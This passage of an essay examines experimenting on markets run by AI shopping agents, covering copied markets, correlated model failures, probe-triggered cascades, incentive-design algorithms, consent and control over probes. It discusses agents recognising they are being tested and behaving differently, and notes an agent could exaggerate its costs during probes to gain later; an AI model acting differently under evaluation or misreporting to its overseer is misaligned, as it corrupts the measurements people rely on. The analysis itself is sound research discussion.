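The larger advantage is that an experimenter can copy agents. Anthropic could compare the price of one item under two different sellers because it ran the same market several times, which nobody can do with a human town. If items differ in value by about $20 and bargaining adds a random difference of about $5, comparing the same item in two copies of the market removes the variation in value. The variance falls from 425 to 25, so 94 observations give about the same precision as 1,600 comparisons of different items.

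Copies also let experimenters run dangerous tests offline. They could give a copied agent a sudden loss of credit or a false rumour and see what it does, without risking anyone's savings. But copies of individual agents do not reproduce the whole market. In Anthropic's experiment, an Opus seller got $24.18 on average from a Haiku buyer and $18.63 from another Opus agent, so the price depended on the pair. With 100 kinds of agent there are 4,950 different pairs, and larger groups may behave in ways that no pair does. Bansal and colleagues warn that parts of a market that work well separately can fail together, and that some failures appear only at scale.

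A single experimenter might not have the logs either. Firms already decide which agents may trade with them. Digiday reports that Amazon cut off Meta's shopping agent, while Walmart plans to admit it on Walmart's terms. A regulator that wanted records from a whole economy would need thousands of such firms to cooperate, or a law requiring them to share.

### What would make it dearer

Comparing fifty markets is useful only if they are separate, but agents that can move between markets in seconds would look for the best price in all of them. This would cause the same interference as giving a discount to half the riders in a town. The experimenter could forbid agents to trade across markets, but the results would then describe an economy with that restriction.

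Shared models add to the risk. Suppose 50 markets are probed, and each probe has a 2% chance of making the agents in that market behave badly. If the markets use unrelated agents, one market fails on average and the others carry on. If all 50 use the same model, and the fault lies in the model, there is a 2% chance that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but in the second there may be no healthy market left to compare with or fall back on. Using models from several companies would help only if their faults differed, and every model that Bansal and colleagues tested preferred the first offer.

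An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The model and the people both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. The study did not measure whether recognising a test would change a model's behaviour in a market. Newer models may be better at recognising tests.

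Suppose agents change their purchases by 0.5 for each point of a price change, but recognise and ignore 40% of the probes. The estimated response then tends to 0.3, however long the test lasts. After 1,600 observations its standard error is 0.05, so the experimenter would be confident in an estimate four standard errors below the true value.

As a precaution, an experimenter can make probes look like ordinary events, for example by drawing them from the same range as sellers' own price changes. If agents react differently to probes than to those price changes, they may be detecting the probes. Seeking the public's consent makes secrecy harder, however, because agents that can search the web could read any public announcement of the probes.

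### A planner that learns while it sets incentives

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a simpler version of this problem. A planner wants a group of agents to act in a certain way, as when an electricity company wants customers to shift their demand. The planner cannot give orders or see what different actions cost the agents. It can only attach a payment or charge to each unit of an agent's action. The agents then settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent would gain by changing only its own action.

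The planner infers each agent's hidden costs from its settled responses. A customer who is paid 10 cents for every unit saved will keep saving until the next unit would cost 10 cents in inconvenience, so the planner learns the customer's marginal cost at that point. It varies the payment to learn the marginal cost at other points. It discards responses from customers who have already saved as much as possible, because these are less informative, and uses least squares to estimate each agent's costs from the rest.

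The planner keeps a running total of its information to decide when to probe. When the total falls below a threshold that grows like √t·log t after t rounds, the planner sets the next payments at random. Otherwise it sets them by certainty equivalence. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true costs. They define regret as the sum of the squared extra cost in each round, and show that it grows no faster than √t·log t. The share of rounds spent probing falls by about 85% between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000.

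The probes do not become smaller, though. In their simulation with three agents, the random payments had a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the best payments ranged in size from 0.4 to 6.4. An economy probed this way would keep receiving large random shocks, but less and less often.

The proof also assumes that the planner uses the right form of equation for the agents' costs. In another simulation of two agents whose costs did not fit the equation, the error in the payments levelled off above zero. If the agents' costs vary at random from one round to the next, the planner can still learn them by issuing each probe three times.

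Lasting changes are harder to handle, and replacing a model could cause one. The running total would still include the information about the old agents, so the planner would seldom probe, and it does not update its estimates between probes. It could therefore keep applying the wrong payments for a long time, although an operator who knew the date of the change could reset the total. This is an inference from the algorithm, which Vasileiou and colleagues did not test on agents that are replaced. Their agents also respond honestly to each payment. An agent that understood the scheme could exaggerate its costs during probes to earn more later.

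### When a probe starts a cascade

In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices suddenly collapsed, which researchers attribute largely to automated trading programs reacting to one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash in a permeable sandbox could spread to the ordinary economy.

A probe could trigger such a chain. Suppose a fall in price makes agents sell, and their sales cause a further fall g times as large. If g is 0.5, a probe of a quarter of a point moves the price by half a point in total, and if g is 0.9, by two and a half points. If g is 1.1, each fall is 10% larger than the last. With one round of selling per second, the falls are then 1.6 times the size of the first after five seconds and about 300 times after a minute. Operators can stop a grid test by hand, but in a fast market of agents a program would have to stop the probe, and someone would have to check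 beforehand that this also stops the selling.

The experimenter does not know g in advance, since measuring it is one purpose of the test. It would be safer to start with very small probes in a few markets that are weakly connected to the rest, and to increase them only while the measured g stays well below 1. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents as one form of partial insulation. But the better the insulation, the less the experimenter learns about how trouble spreads, and they accept that a sandbox with no links to the outside would be useless.

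### Quiet markets and unnoticed losses

Avoiding probes has risks too. An adaptive controller can drift during a calm period and then burst into instability, and agents that keep learning could do something similar. While prices are steady, nothing in their data would correct a wrong idea of how to react to a bank failure. Calm can also hide the agents' preference for the first offer, which costs customers nothing while all the offers are alike but becomes expensive when the fastest seller raises its price. Nobody has shown such drift in the two markets described above, because the agents in one did not learn and the other lasted only a week.

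Probing would also harm people who never agreed to it. The employees in Anthropic's experiment had volunteered, but the company did not tell them until the end that some would have a weaker agent. Their losses were only on paper, because goods really changed hands only in the copy of the market where everyone had Opus. Even when they saw the results, they hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is not far from chance.

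An experimenter could not rely on complaints to show that a probe was doing harm. It would have to calculate each person's losses from the logs and compensate them. Under Target's current terms, by contrast, whatever an agent buys for a shopper counts as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday, so the customer pays for the agent's mistakes.

### Who holds the controls

Whoever runs the probes learns how everyone else's agents respond, and could use this to steer them. In the model of Vasileiou and colleagues, a planner who knows the agents' costs can bring about any feasible combination of actions by choosing the right payments. The mathematics also works if the planner's goal, which they call a social cost, is a platform's profit or a government's hold on power.

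A company that supplied the model behind most agents would have even more power, since it could see how they behaved and change them with an update. It could experiment without telling anyone, while a public regulator would first need legal authority. A law could limit this power by requiring approval from an independent body, a published maximum size for probes and a permanent record of them. The public could receive the results at the same time as the experimenter. The experimenter could give the exact schedule to the independent body and publish it only after the test, to keep agents from recognising the probes.
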